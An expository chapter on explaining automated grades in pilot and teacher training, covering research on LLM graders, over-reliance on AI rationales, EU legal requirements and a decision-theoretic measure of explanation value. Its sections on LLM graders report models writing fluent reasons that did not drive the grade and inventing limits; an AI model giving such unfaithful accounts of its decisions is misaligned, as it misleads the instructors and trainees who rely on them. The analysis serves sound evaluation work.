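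A training organization can avoid Wisconsin's problem by recording what the instructor did, if anything, after each warning and how the trainee performed afterwards. If it also introduces the warnings at a random half of its sites first, it can compare the two halves before extending the warnings to the remaining sites.

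## Written reasons for an automated grade

Instructors already comment on trainees' work in sentences, so a written explanation is easier for them to use than a chart of SHAP values. It can name the competency, describe what the trainee did and suggest what to practise next. Language models can write such comments in seconds, but the reasons they give may sound right without having influenced the grade.

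### An assessment tool for trainee teachers

In *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an explanatory tool called XIA with 21 trainee teachers in China who were about to start work in high schools. XIA uses a student's answers to a mathematics test to estimate how well the student has mastered each topic, from 0 to 100 per cent. It makes these estimates with a neural network that accounts for how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger students from weaker ones.

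One set of screens supports decisions with statistics, such as question difficulty, common errors and comparisons with the class, and adds written teaching suggestions. A further set explains the estimates in four ways:

- **Evidence:** a written conclusion cites the student's answers.
- **Interpretation:** a diagram links the answers to topics and to the estimates.
- **Contrasts:** the teacher can change an answer and see how the estimate moves. In one example, a student who gets only the first of three questions right has an estimate of 40 per cent. If the student had got only the second one right, it would be 34 per cent, so the first question counts for more.
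- **Counterfactuals:** a teacher who disagrees with the estimate enters her own, and the software shows which questions such a student would probably get right.

Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals show what record would produce a different score. XIA's predict the answers expected at a different level of mastery, so a teacher can use them to test her own opinion.

The prediction can look more certain than it is. In one example, the software estimates 52 per cent, the teacher estimates 34, and the screen shows that a student at 34 per cent would probably get all three questions wrong. The software can produce such a pattern by counting every question with less than a 50 per cent chance of success as wrong. If the chance is 40 per cent for each question, independently, three wrong answers is the most likely single pattern, but its probability is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22 per cent. A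 student with one right answer would also fit the teacher's estimate. One participant who had estimated 30 per cent saw that this "would mean the student got everything wrong" and began to doubt her judgement. Showing her the probability for each question might have prevented that doubt.

### Errors before and after

Wei and colleagues randomly assigned the trainee teachers to three groups of seven. Everyone first judged students' mastery without the tool. All three groups then received a short lesson on the theory, a demonstration of the complete tool and time to explore it. Finally, they judged new students, the control group without the tool, the decision-support group with the statistics, and the full-support group with both the statistics and the explanations.

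The researchers measured the distance between each judgement and a reference value in two ways:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error in one judgement and $n$ is the number of judgements. The mean absolute error (MAE) weights every point of error equally, while the root mean square error (RMSE) gives large errors more weight. Four errors of 10 points give 10 on both measures. Three perfect judgements and one error of 40 points also give an MAE of 10, but an RMSE of 20.

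| Group | MAE before | MAE after | RMSE before | RMSE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.8 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 15.9 |
| Decision support | 17.6 | 14.3 | 20.4 | 17.0 |
| Full support | 16.5 | 10.2 | 19.0 | 12.4 |

Only the full-support group improved significantly on its own earlier results (p = 0.009 for MAE and 0.023 for RMSE). Its MAE fell by 5.0 percentage points of mastery more than the control group's, and its RMSE by 4.5 points more, but neither difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.46 and 0.32).

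Those two p-values do not fit the rest of the results. The published changes within each group imply p-values of about 0.08 for MAE and 0.16 for RMSE, so the paper may have swapped two rows of a table. By the same calculation, the effect on MAE could be anything from 1 point worse than having no tool to 11 points better. The evidence for the tool is somewhat stronger than the paper suggests, but still inconclusive.

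Wei and colleagues also argue that the explanations especially helped teachers avoid severe misjudgements, because RMSE fell by more points than MAE. But RMSE started higher. In relative terms, it fell by 35 per cent and MAE by 38 per cent, so large errors shrank no faster than small ones.

Two gaps in the study limit what instructors can conclude from it. Every group had explored the complete tool before the second test, so the groups could differ only in what they saw during that test. Wei and colleagues report no later test in which users worked without the tool, so the improvement may reflect better judgement or just a useful number on the screen. They also report no cases in which the tool was wrong. The reference values came from the same kind of neural network, given about 25 questions per topic, so a teacher who repeated the network's systematic mistakes would have appeared to improve.

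The full-support group's gains in reflection and self-regulation were about 0.8 points larger than the control group's on questionnaires with seven-point scales. The decision-support group, which received no explanations, gained almost as much. The two groups with the tool differed significantly only in their beliefs about what assessment is for.

Before building XIA, the researchers interviewed seven experienced teachers. All seven wanted to know the reasons for an automated result, and six said they would challenge a result that conflicted with their own view. One teacher said she would rely on her own judgement "unless the explanation is convincing". This is sensible only if results with convincing explanations are usually correct.

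### How a language model writes a grade and a reason

A language model grades by continuing a text. The software gives it the rubric, the trainee's answer and instructions, and the model adds one fragment at a time, each depending on everything before it. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, a 2025 paper, describes a system that prompts the model for intermediate reasoning as well as a judgement. A simple program then extracts the grade from the text. The developers compare these grades with experts' grades and, where they differ, use the model's reasoning to find flaws in the rubric.

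The order of the grade and the reason matters. Let $x$ be everything in the prompt, $g$ the grade and $r$ the reason. If the model writes the grade first, the probability of the whole output is

$$P(g, r \mid x) = P(g \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, g)$$

The first factor does not contain $r$, so the written reason cannot have influenced the grade. The model composes it to follow a grade that is already in the text. If the reason comes first, the probability is

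$$P(g, r \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,P(g \mid x, r)$$

The reason can now influence the grade, but so can everything else in $x$. The model might lower a grade because of clumsy spelling while giving only a missing step as its reason. In *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments*, Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar (2026) warn that a model's explanation can be fluent but inconsistent with its decision. They write about exam questions, but the warning applies here too. They recommend adding feature attributions and a separate verification step.

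The grades can still be accurate. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) used language models to grade a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best set-up had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. On a second exam, however, adding a preamble to the prompt made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate. A reason that discusses only the student's answer would not reveal this influence. Additional training on about 3,900 graded examples almost removed the models' sensitivity to prompts that told them to act as harsh graders.

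Repeating the request can also change the result. In *New Article*, Mühlhoff summarizes tests of two widely used grading tools, FelloFish and Edaira, whose assessments of identical texts varied substantially. An instructor can't see this variation from a single result, but she could submit the same work twice to check for it.

### A flight instructor built on language models

Simulator recordings contain numbers, so developers have to turn them into text before a language model can comment on them. *Creating a Scalable Virtual Flight Instructor Using Large Language Models* (Sullivan, Tauzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how Lockheed Martin did this for a Cessna 172. The simulator recorded more than 600 variables 30 times a second, far more than the models could take in. The software kept one reading every two seconds, selected the variables relevant to the manoeuvre, converted the units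 and wrote the values as labelled lists, such as "VELOCITY (Kts)" followed by 94, 100, 111, 111 and 108.

The models also needed a description of good flying. The developers stored the aircraft's manual and six publications from the US aviation authority in searchable form. For each manoeuvre, the software retrieved the passages closest in meaning to the request and added them to the prompt. With this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, a developer can add another aircraft by supplying its manual instead of writing new rules. Boeing's system, by contrast, requires an author to define every event.

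The model then gave a lower and an upper limit for each variable and indicated whether the student had stayed between them. Sullivan and colleagues compared this output with an answer key. Llama 3.3 scored highest of the four models they tried, with 71.16 per cent of the available points.

That figure is weaker evidence about grading than it seems. Choosing the right document earned 15 points, and each relevant variable could earn 4. With 15 variables, a run that chose the right document and scored 71 per cent overall would have earned only 64 per cent of the points for the variables. Each model also completed 140 runs on the same two flights, one take-off and one landing, so the test shows how consistent the output was but not how well it would work for other students.

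Sullivan and colleagues found three common errors:

- The model invented limits. The retrieved text gave a speed range of 0 to 120 knots, but the output gave 0 to 65, and 65 appeared nowhere in the retrieved material.
- It confused positive and negative values, for example by expecting +7.5 feet per second from a student who should have been descending at 7.5.
- It made arithmetical mistakes, including about whether a value was inside the permitted range.

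The researchers tried to prevent the arithmetic mistakes by calculating minimums, maximums and averages in advance, but the score barely changed. Their printed example of these statistics wrongly gives a maximum speed of 108 knots for a list that includes 111, and an average vertical speed of 8 feet per second for readings that average 6.4. If the program made the same mistakes, the model received wrong statistics presented as correct.

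The description of the landing also lists "Spoilers: Not Deployed" among the student's faults, although a Cessna 172 has no spoilers. A flight instructor would notice this immediately, but a beginner might not. No instructors or students read the feedback as part of the study. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

### Does the cited evidence exist?

An instructor can begin by looking for the evidence that a reason cites. For a flight, she has to check both the recording and the standard. For example, the software might report "94 knots, above the limit of 65" when the recording does show 94 knots but the manual has no limit of 65. A busy instructor can easily miss the invented limit because the reading is real.

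Software can make this check quick by attaching a time to every observation and a page number to every standard. The time should link to the full recording, because the prototype kept only one in every 60 readings and its list of values could miss a brief mistake, such as an abrupt pull on the controls just before touchdown.

Many published comparisons of written reasons don't test whether the reasons led to the grade. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) measures how similar models' reasons are in meaning to people's. A model could score well by writing what raters usually write, even if the answer lacks the fault described. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) defines a faithful reason as one supported by the model's computation "or the provided evidence". These two kinds of support are different, because a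 reason can cite accurate evidence that didn't affect the grade.

### Does the grade change without it?

A developer can also apply the deletion test to the evidence in a written reason. Suppose a language model reads the flight transcript of the captain who kept every task for herself after an engine failure. It gives her a 2 for workload management and cites two pieces of evidence: she turned down the first officer's offer to brief the cabin crew, and she did not return to an interrupted checklist.

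The developer can delete the refused offer, but the checklist fault is something the captain did not do, so the developer has to add a line in which the captain resumes the checklist. Each version needs several runs because the grade may vary between runs of the same version. The results below are invented.

| Version of the transcript | Runs that gave a 2, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 9 |
| Refused offer removed | 8 |
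| Captain resumes the checklist | 3 |
| Unrelated remark about the weather removed | 9 |

The checklist clearly affected the grade. Removing the refused offer changed the result in only one run, which could be chance, so an instructor who built the next exercise around delegation would be relying on the part of the reason with weaker evidence. The offer may still have counted, because if either fault alone is enough for a 2, removing one at a time will make both look unimportant. The developer should therefore also change both together.

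*From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) tests explanations of automated teaching-quality scores by removing sentences from the input and measuring how much the score changes. Removing random sentences had almost no effect. Removing the sentences that SHAP ranked highest changed the score substantially more than removing those that language models had selected in their reasons. The paper concludes that the models' reasons are currently unreliable as faithful justifications. The test favours SHAP, because SHAP also calculates importance by leaving out parts of the input. Still, an instructor who wants to know what moved a score would do better with highlighted sentences from SHAP than with a paragraph from a language model.

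### Wrong grades with convincing reasons

Teachers sometimes leave a wrong grade in place even when they have the evidence to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's answer that deserved either an 8 or a 2 out of 10 but had been given a 5. A list marked each of the answer's five parts as correct or incorrect, so anyone could work out the right grade. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to AI, and each teacher then gave their own grade.

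When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' grades were an average of 1.39 points from the correct grade if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points if it was labelled as AI's. The researchers report that this error was 22 per cent larger with AI, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points, while the plain averages differ by 14 per cent. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. This pattern is awkward for a training organization because a harsh error can hold back a trainee who is ready.

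The experiment varied the label and gave no written reason for the 5. The most direct evidence on written reasons is the study by Chen and colleagues, in which written reasons increased over-reliance and highlighted passages did not. A larger test may come from Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), who registered a trial with about 1,500 teachers in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*. Teachers would see no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with information about the rubric and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI grades would be wrong. The registry entry gives no results. If teachers in the third group accept more wrong grades, the trial will not show whether the reason or the rubric information was responsible, because they receive both.

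Studies of fact-checking are consistent with Chen and colleagues' results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw a model's judgement with its evidence and reasoning did worse than people without help on the cases the model got wrong (p < 0.001). Evidence without the judgement did not have this effect. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for checking AI answers against a source document. People relied on the answers more when they had written explanations than when they had the document alone. They relied on the answers less when they had retrieved passages, sometimes too little. They did not trust the explanations any more than the passages or the document.

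A fluent reason can sway people toward or away from a grade. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that model-written arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people found it. The arguments also changed other language models' ratings, so a developer who uses a second model to check a grade should probably hide the first model's reason from it.

### When written reasons help

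Reasons tied to specific evidence can improve decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with AI, and explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 per cent. Showing disagreement may also help. The fact-checkers in *Human-AI Complementarity* seemed to over-rely less when they saw two contrasting judgements. For a borderline grade, software could show the best case for a 2 beside the best case for a 3, each with timestamps from the recording.

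Written comments may be more useful as advice to the trainee than as a justification of the grade. According to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, a randomized trial in a large economics course let teaching assistants adopt, edit or discard AI-written feedback and change its rubric judgements. Students' essay revisions improved. This result is compatible with the evidence of over-reliance, because good advice can help a student even if the model's grade is a little off.

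People who trust software more may be less likely to check it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), fact-checkers who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.29). The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work.

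An airline could create this problem unintentionally. A grade of 1 or 2 requires recorded behaviours. The software can fill these in for its own grade, but an instructor who lowers a 3 to a 2 has to write them herself at the end of a long session. The airline could instead leave that field on the form empty and have the instructor choose the behaviours and their times from the recording, whether she accepts or changes the grade.

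## What European law requires an explanation to contain

European Union law partly determines what a training organization must tell people about an automated grade. The AI Act of 2024 regulates software according to its intended use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights when a computer makes decisions about them, and EASA is developing its own rules for AI in aviation. These rules help trainees challenge a decision and users overrule the software, but an instructor also has to work out what to teach next.

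### When the AI Act treats scoring as high-risk

The Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk. Two entries in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, are relevant here. In the amended text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, point 3(b) covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes in educational and vocational training institutions, including when the results are used to steer a person's learning. Point 4(b) covers systems that monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of people at work.

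Software that grades student pilots at a flight school fits the first entry. An airline's pilots are employees, so software that grades them in recurrent simulator training probably fits the second. Software that grades a surgical resident could fit both if she works for the hospital that trains her.

The European Commission has published examples in draft guidelines, which it released in May 2026 and opened for comment until 23 July, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The education examples differ mostly in whether the output counts towards a grade. The Commission's *Education and vocational training* includes a learning assistant whose reports help a teacher decide final grades, and excludes a pronunciation tool whose feedback only the student uses. McGill's Virtual Operative Assistant would be harder to place because it gives feedback for practice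 but also controls whether a trainee may start the second step, which looks like steering the trainee's learning.

The European Commission's *Employment* doesn't classify software as high-risk if it assesses an employee's progress in voluntary training and reports only to that employee. An airline's simulator evaluation is different because the pilot can't opt out and the result can stop her from flying passengers. The Commission doesn't discuss this case, although it treats an AI vision test for recruiting pilots as high-risk.

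Having an instructor confirm every grade does not change the classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and that requiring human involvement is not enough to avoid the high-risk category. A provider also cannot avoid it by splitting the software into parts that each seem low-risk. If one module detects behaviours, another proposes a grade and a third writes the reason, the Commission would assess them as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

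The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a listed system that profiles people. It adopts the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes automated processing that evaluates a person's performance at work. Software that grades a named pilot's workload management from a recording seems to fit that definition, so the exemption is unlikely to apply.

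It is less clear whether point 4(b) covers a tool that checks the instructors. The European Commission exempts software that flags unusual grading patterns for a human to investigate. An airline could use such a tool to measure concordance. But if it also used the results to evaluate individual instructors, the software would be monitoring their performance as employees, and point 4(b) might apply.

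### What the Act gives an instructor, and when

The amendments in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. They did not reword Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86, so the original text of these articles in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) still applies.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires | Applies from |
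|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developer and training organization | Measures to support staff in learning about AI, with no guaranteed level of knowledge | 2 February 2025; relaxed in July 2026 |
| 13 | Developer | Instructions that let users interpret the output, including information about accuracy and limitations | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Developer, with measures for the user to carry out | A design that lets the person in charge understand the output, disregard it or override it, and stay alert to over-reliance | 2 December 2027 |
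| 26 | Training organization | Oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Training organization | On request, an explanation to the affected person of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |

Article 13 would help an instructor judge how far to trust the system's scores in general. It requires the developer to state the system's accuracy and how it was measured, but it does not specify which measure to use. A developer could therefore publish only the overall accuracy, and the instructor would learn little about the grades that matter most. A model can be right most of the time and still miss most of the performances that deserve a 2, as the simplest of CAE's neural networks did.

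Articles 14 and 26 protect the instructor's power to disagree with an automated grade. If she needs a manager's permission to change one, she arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. The requirement about over-reliance is harder to meet. A warning on the screen might make her aware of the tendency to over-rely on automated grades, but the experiments on written reasons suggest that a persuasive explanation can increase it.

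None of these articles clearly entitles her to a reason for each score. Article 13 requires instructions for the system as a whole. They must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A developer might therefore comply by providing a good manual and a display that shows very little about the individual trainee.

Article 86 covers individual decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU, in *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organizations that use AI, interprets the article as covering decisions in which a human takes part. This matters because instructors will confirm most automated grades.

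It is unclear whether a pilot can already use Article 86. The amendments did not postpone it, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Also, under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An airline that buys scoring software in 2027 and never changes it significantly might therefore avoid the high-risk duties altogether.

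Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that, since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban also covers workplaces and applies to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A developer who wants to score a trainee's self-control from her facial expression would have to show that the safety exception applies. The ban does not cover measuring how long she takes to return to a checklist.

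### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that information must convey. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. The information it sent even suggested that her credit was very good.

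An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose the data it used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores covering the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check this information. The EU court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

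A complex formula alone does not meet that standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The court reasoned that the right exists so that a person can give her view of an automated decision and contest it, which she can't do unless she understands the reasons for it. Even a complete and correct formula may not make those reasons clear to her. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the organization from explaining it.

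The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used and how, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual format that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and it has the same limit. A trainee pilot could use such an explanation to correct a wrong flight date, but not to learn whether flying sooner would have helped her.

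The words "actually applied" also require an explanation to be faithful. If a language model writes a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the grade, that reason does not describe the procedure that produced the grade. In the customer's case, the information she received pointed to the opposite of the actual result. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it obtained the actual result, and that the logic involved included an explanation of any difference between that result and the one it had told her.

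An organization cannot refuse to give any explanation just because of commercial secrecy. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An airline that buys scoring software should therefore make sure its contract gives it enough information to answer a pilot's request.

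### When an instructor takes part

This right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An instructor who watches the session and forms her own view before consulting the score is making the decision herself, but the decision may be solely automated if she just approves forty automated grades at the end of the day.

Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling about the credit agency SCHUFA, in which the court treated a score as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. One company had passed that score to another, so it is unclear how far the ruling extends to an airline's own software and instructors. If a similar test applies, the airline's records would matter because they could show how often instructors change a proposed grade and whether they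 look at the recording first.

A pilot's right under the GDPR to an explanation of the software's logic weakens as the instructor judges more independently. Article 86 of the AI Act should eventually narrow this gap. Until then, a pilot can use the GDPR's general right of access to request her personal data, which should include the score and the measurements behind it, even if an instructor made the final decision. Other people's rights can limit this access, and a list of measurements may not explain much.

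### EASA's meaning of explainability

EASA's guidance comes closer to the instructor's needs because it considers the person using the system. The agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. The detail and timing have to suit the user. The paper separates explanations for users during operation from those for developers or accident investigators. A user's explanation should help her judge whether the output is appropriate.

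During the debriefing, an explanation for an instructor could give a behaviour and a time in the recording, with the full list of measurements available if she wants it. An engineer investigating a series of wrong grades would need much more detail but could wait a week for it.

EASA's concept paper lists the assessment of training performance among its example uses, but the paper is guidance, and an airline does not break the law by departing from it. In November 2025, EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI. A later proposal will cover how they apply to particular areas of aviation. Neither document by itself requires an airline to explain automated grades to its instructors.

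The 2026 amendments create another possible route. When the Commission writes certain aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, including rules for pilot training and air operations, it must now take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. A *safety component* is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. It is doubtful that most grading tools would qualify, because a tool could contribute to the release of an unsafe pilot only through an instructor's decision, perhaps months before anything went wrong.

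### One pilot's extra training

Suppose an airline's software proposes a 1 for a first officer's workload management and the instructor confirms it. Under the ordinary grading rules, the pilot needs additional simulator training before she can return to unsupervised line flying. She asks for an explanation and receives this invented reply:

> The software assessed your workload management from the simulator recording. It used the time you took to return to interrupted checklists and the share of tasks you delegated. It proposed a 1, and your instructor reviewed the recording and confirmed the score. If you had returned to the longest interrupted checklist within 60 seconds instead of 180, the software would have proposed a 2.

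If the reply is accurate, it would probably satisfy Article 86 once that right can be used, because it gives the software's role and the main elements of the decision. It also seems to meet the standard in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, if the GDPR right applies, because the pilot learns which data counted and how the result could have been different. She can object that a controller kept her talking for two of the three minutes. The reply is weaker by EASA's standard, because the instructor needed this information, along with the time of the interruption, before she confirmed the grade.

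The reply still does not show what the pilot should practise, because the recording cannot show why she returned late, as with the captain's unfinished checklist. If she was doing too much herself, she should practise delegating. If she forgot where she had stopped, she should learn a reliable way to mark her place. If she thought the remaining items could wait, she should go over the procedure.

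The counterfactual could even lead an instructor to choose the wrong exercise. Drilling the pilot to resume every checklist within a minute may improve her next score but teach her to look away from the flight path too soon. The reply also leaves out what made the situation unsafe, which is the difference between a 1 and a 2. If the crew had forgotten to secure a failed engine, for example, the next exercise should include that risk.

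Finally, another instructor may teach the additional session and never receive the explanation they need. The rights under the GDPR and Article 86 belong to the pilot, who has to ask for the explanation. Unless the airline passes on the reasons, that instructor might start the session knowing only that the pilot scored 1 for workload management.

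## Measuring what an explanation adds to a decision

An explanation can meet every legal requirement without changing the instructor's choice. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes judging explanations by how much they improve a specific decision. Before anyone tests an explanation on people, the method also estimates how much improvement is possible.

### The parts of a decision

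The proposal comes from decision theory, which describes a choice by its possible actions, an unknown state of the world, the utility of each action in each state, and the available information. Suppose an instructor must decide whether to give a trainee an extra session. The state is whether the trainee needs it, which she cannot know for certain. The utility is a number that measures how good each result is. The figures in this example are invented.

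| Instructor's choice | Trainee needs the session | Trainee does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra session | 1 | 0.6 |
| No extra session | 0 | 1 |

An unnecessary extra session wastes time and money, but skipping a needed one is worse. With these utilities, the extra session is the better choice whenever the trainee has more than about a 29 per cent chance of needing it.

Suppose first that the instructor knows only that 30 per cent of trainees need the session, so she has to treat everyone alike. Training everyone yields 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and training nobody yields 0.70. The best she can do without information about individuals is therefore 0.72. In symbols, this is

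$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

where $a$ is the action, $s$ is the state, $u$ is the utility and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all trainees.

Now suppose that training records divide the trainees into two groups. In the first, which contains 40 per cent of them, 60 per cent need the session. In the second, only 10 per cent do. The best policy is to train the first group and not the second, which yields 0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.876. The general formula is

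$$R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid x]\bigr]$$

where $x$ is a trainee's record. The maximum is now inside the average because the instructor can choose a different action for each record.

Guo and colleagues call the difference the *theoretic value of explanation*:

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing = 0.876 - 0.72 = 0.156$$

An explanation of these records can add at most 0.156 to the score the instructor could achieve by training everyone. Gaining the remaining 0.124 needed for a perfect score of 1 would require information that the records do not contain.

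The theoretic value depends heavily on the utilities. If an unnecessary session scored 0.9 instead of 0.6, training would be worthwhile for any trainee with more than a 9 per cent chance of needing it. The best policy would then be to train both groups, with or without the records, so the theoretic value would be zero. A flight school with plenty of spare simulator time might have no use for an explanation of this decision, however good.

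When people disagree about the utilities, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for many of them and reporting the worst case. The worst case in this example is zero, as the cheap session shows, so a school would do better to test only the range of utilities that its instructors and managers consider reasonable.

The school would also have to estimate the probabilities from past trainees. If it has 60 detailed records and no two are alike, a program can memorize who needed the session, and the records will seem to allow perfect decisions. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar records and checking that the resulting policy works almost as well on data held back from the calculation.

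### Why the explanation may help a person but not an ideal reasoner

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the record and the score:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the software's score and $Z$ is the explanation. The software calculates $Z$ from the record and the score, so the ideal reasoner could calculate it herself, and reading it cannot change her best choice. The score is also redundant if her information includes everything the software used. The proof does not apply if the software uses measurements that the instructor cannot see, because she might then learn something new from the explanation.

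The ideal reasoner also knows exactly how often each pattern in the records coincides with a real need for training. An instructor does not, so an explanation can help her in two ways. If her picture of the record is imprecise, perhaps because she cannot take in 700 flight parameters, an explanation such as "returned late to three checklists" is much easier to use. If she understands the record but chooses carelessly under time pressure, the explanation can help her judge whether the score is likely to be right.

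An instructor needs some knowledge to compare the explanation with. Guo and colleagues point out that a person who knows nothing about how the inputs relate to the state has no basis for assessing either the score or the explanation. Even an experienced instructor would be in this position if the explanation cited "Feature 382" from the helicopter study. It would help her more to know how often the software is right about similar trainees.

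### What the instructor can already do

An explanation can add less if the instructor already makes good choices. To estimate how much it can still add, researchers first record her decisions without the explanation, $A^H$. They then calculate $R_{A^H}$, the best result an ideal reasoner could achieve from those decisions alone. Subtracting this from $R_X$ gives the *human-complementary value*, $R_X - R_{A^H}$.

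Suppose that without the explanation the instructor gives the extra session to 75 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second, and that within each group her choices are unrelated to who needs it. Then 43 per cent of the trainees she picks need the session, compared with 19 per cent of the rest. An ideal reasoner who saw only her decisions would follow them, which yields 0.793.

Finally, researchers give the explanation to a random half of the instructors. The *behavioural value* is $B - B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$, the average utility of decisions with the explanation minus the average without it. If instructors with the explanation train 90 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, the average utility of their decisions, $B$, is 0.827.

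| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | $R_X - R_\varnothing$ | 0.876 − 0.720 = 0.156 |
| Human-complementary value | $R_X - R_{A^H}$ | 0.876 − 0.793 = 0.083 |
| Behavioural value | $B - B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$ | 0.827 − 0.793 = 0.034 |

The explanation produced a gain of 0.034, about two-fifths of the 0.083 improvement that was still available.

In this example $R_{A^H}$ equals the instructor's own result, but the two can be very different. An instructor who always trained the wrong group, the second, would get 0.544. Her decisions would still separate the two groups perfectly, so an ideal reasoner would reverse them and achieve 0.876. Her human-complementary value would then be zero, even though an explanation that corrected her mistake would raise her own result to 0.876. Researchers should therefore report the instructor's own result as well.

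Instructors may also know things the recording does not contain, such as a trainee's stated reason for returning late to a checklist. Suppose the instructor still picks 75 per cent of the first group, but now 76 per cent of those she picks need the session and only 12 per cent of the others do. An ideal reasoner with both the records and her decisions would achieve 0.899, so Guo and colleagues would use this as the upper limit instead of 0.876.

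On her own, this better-informed instructor achieves 0.860. If a persuasive explanation made her follow the records every time, she would achieve 0.876. This would count as a success in a trial, although she would have ignored what she learned in the debriefing and fallen short of the 0.899 that was possible.

### Two experiments re-examined

Guo and colleagues applied their method to earlier experiments in which people judged online reviews with help from software. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Highlighting important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

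Highlighting words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points, and the confidence intervals for real and random highlights overlap (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10). Much of the benefit may have come from having any highlights at all, perhaps because they made people read more carefully. The behavioural value measures the effect of adding the display, whatever the cause.

In the other experiment, people decided whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions lacked, and Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the result. They said this after the result was known, but a training organization could use the method before a large trial by asking a few instructors to decide without explanations. If the instructors already made nearly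 all the right choices, it could cancel the trial.

### What the experiments show on average

Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of "370 studies" to show that explanations often fail to improve decisions. That meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), analyzes 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. An effect size is one measured difference, and a single experiment can provide several.

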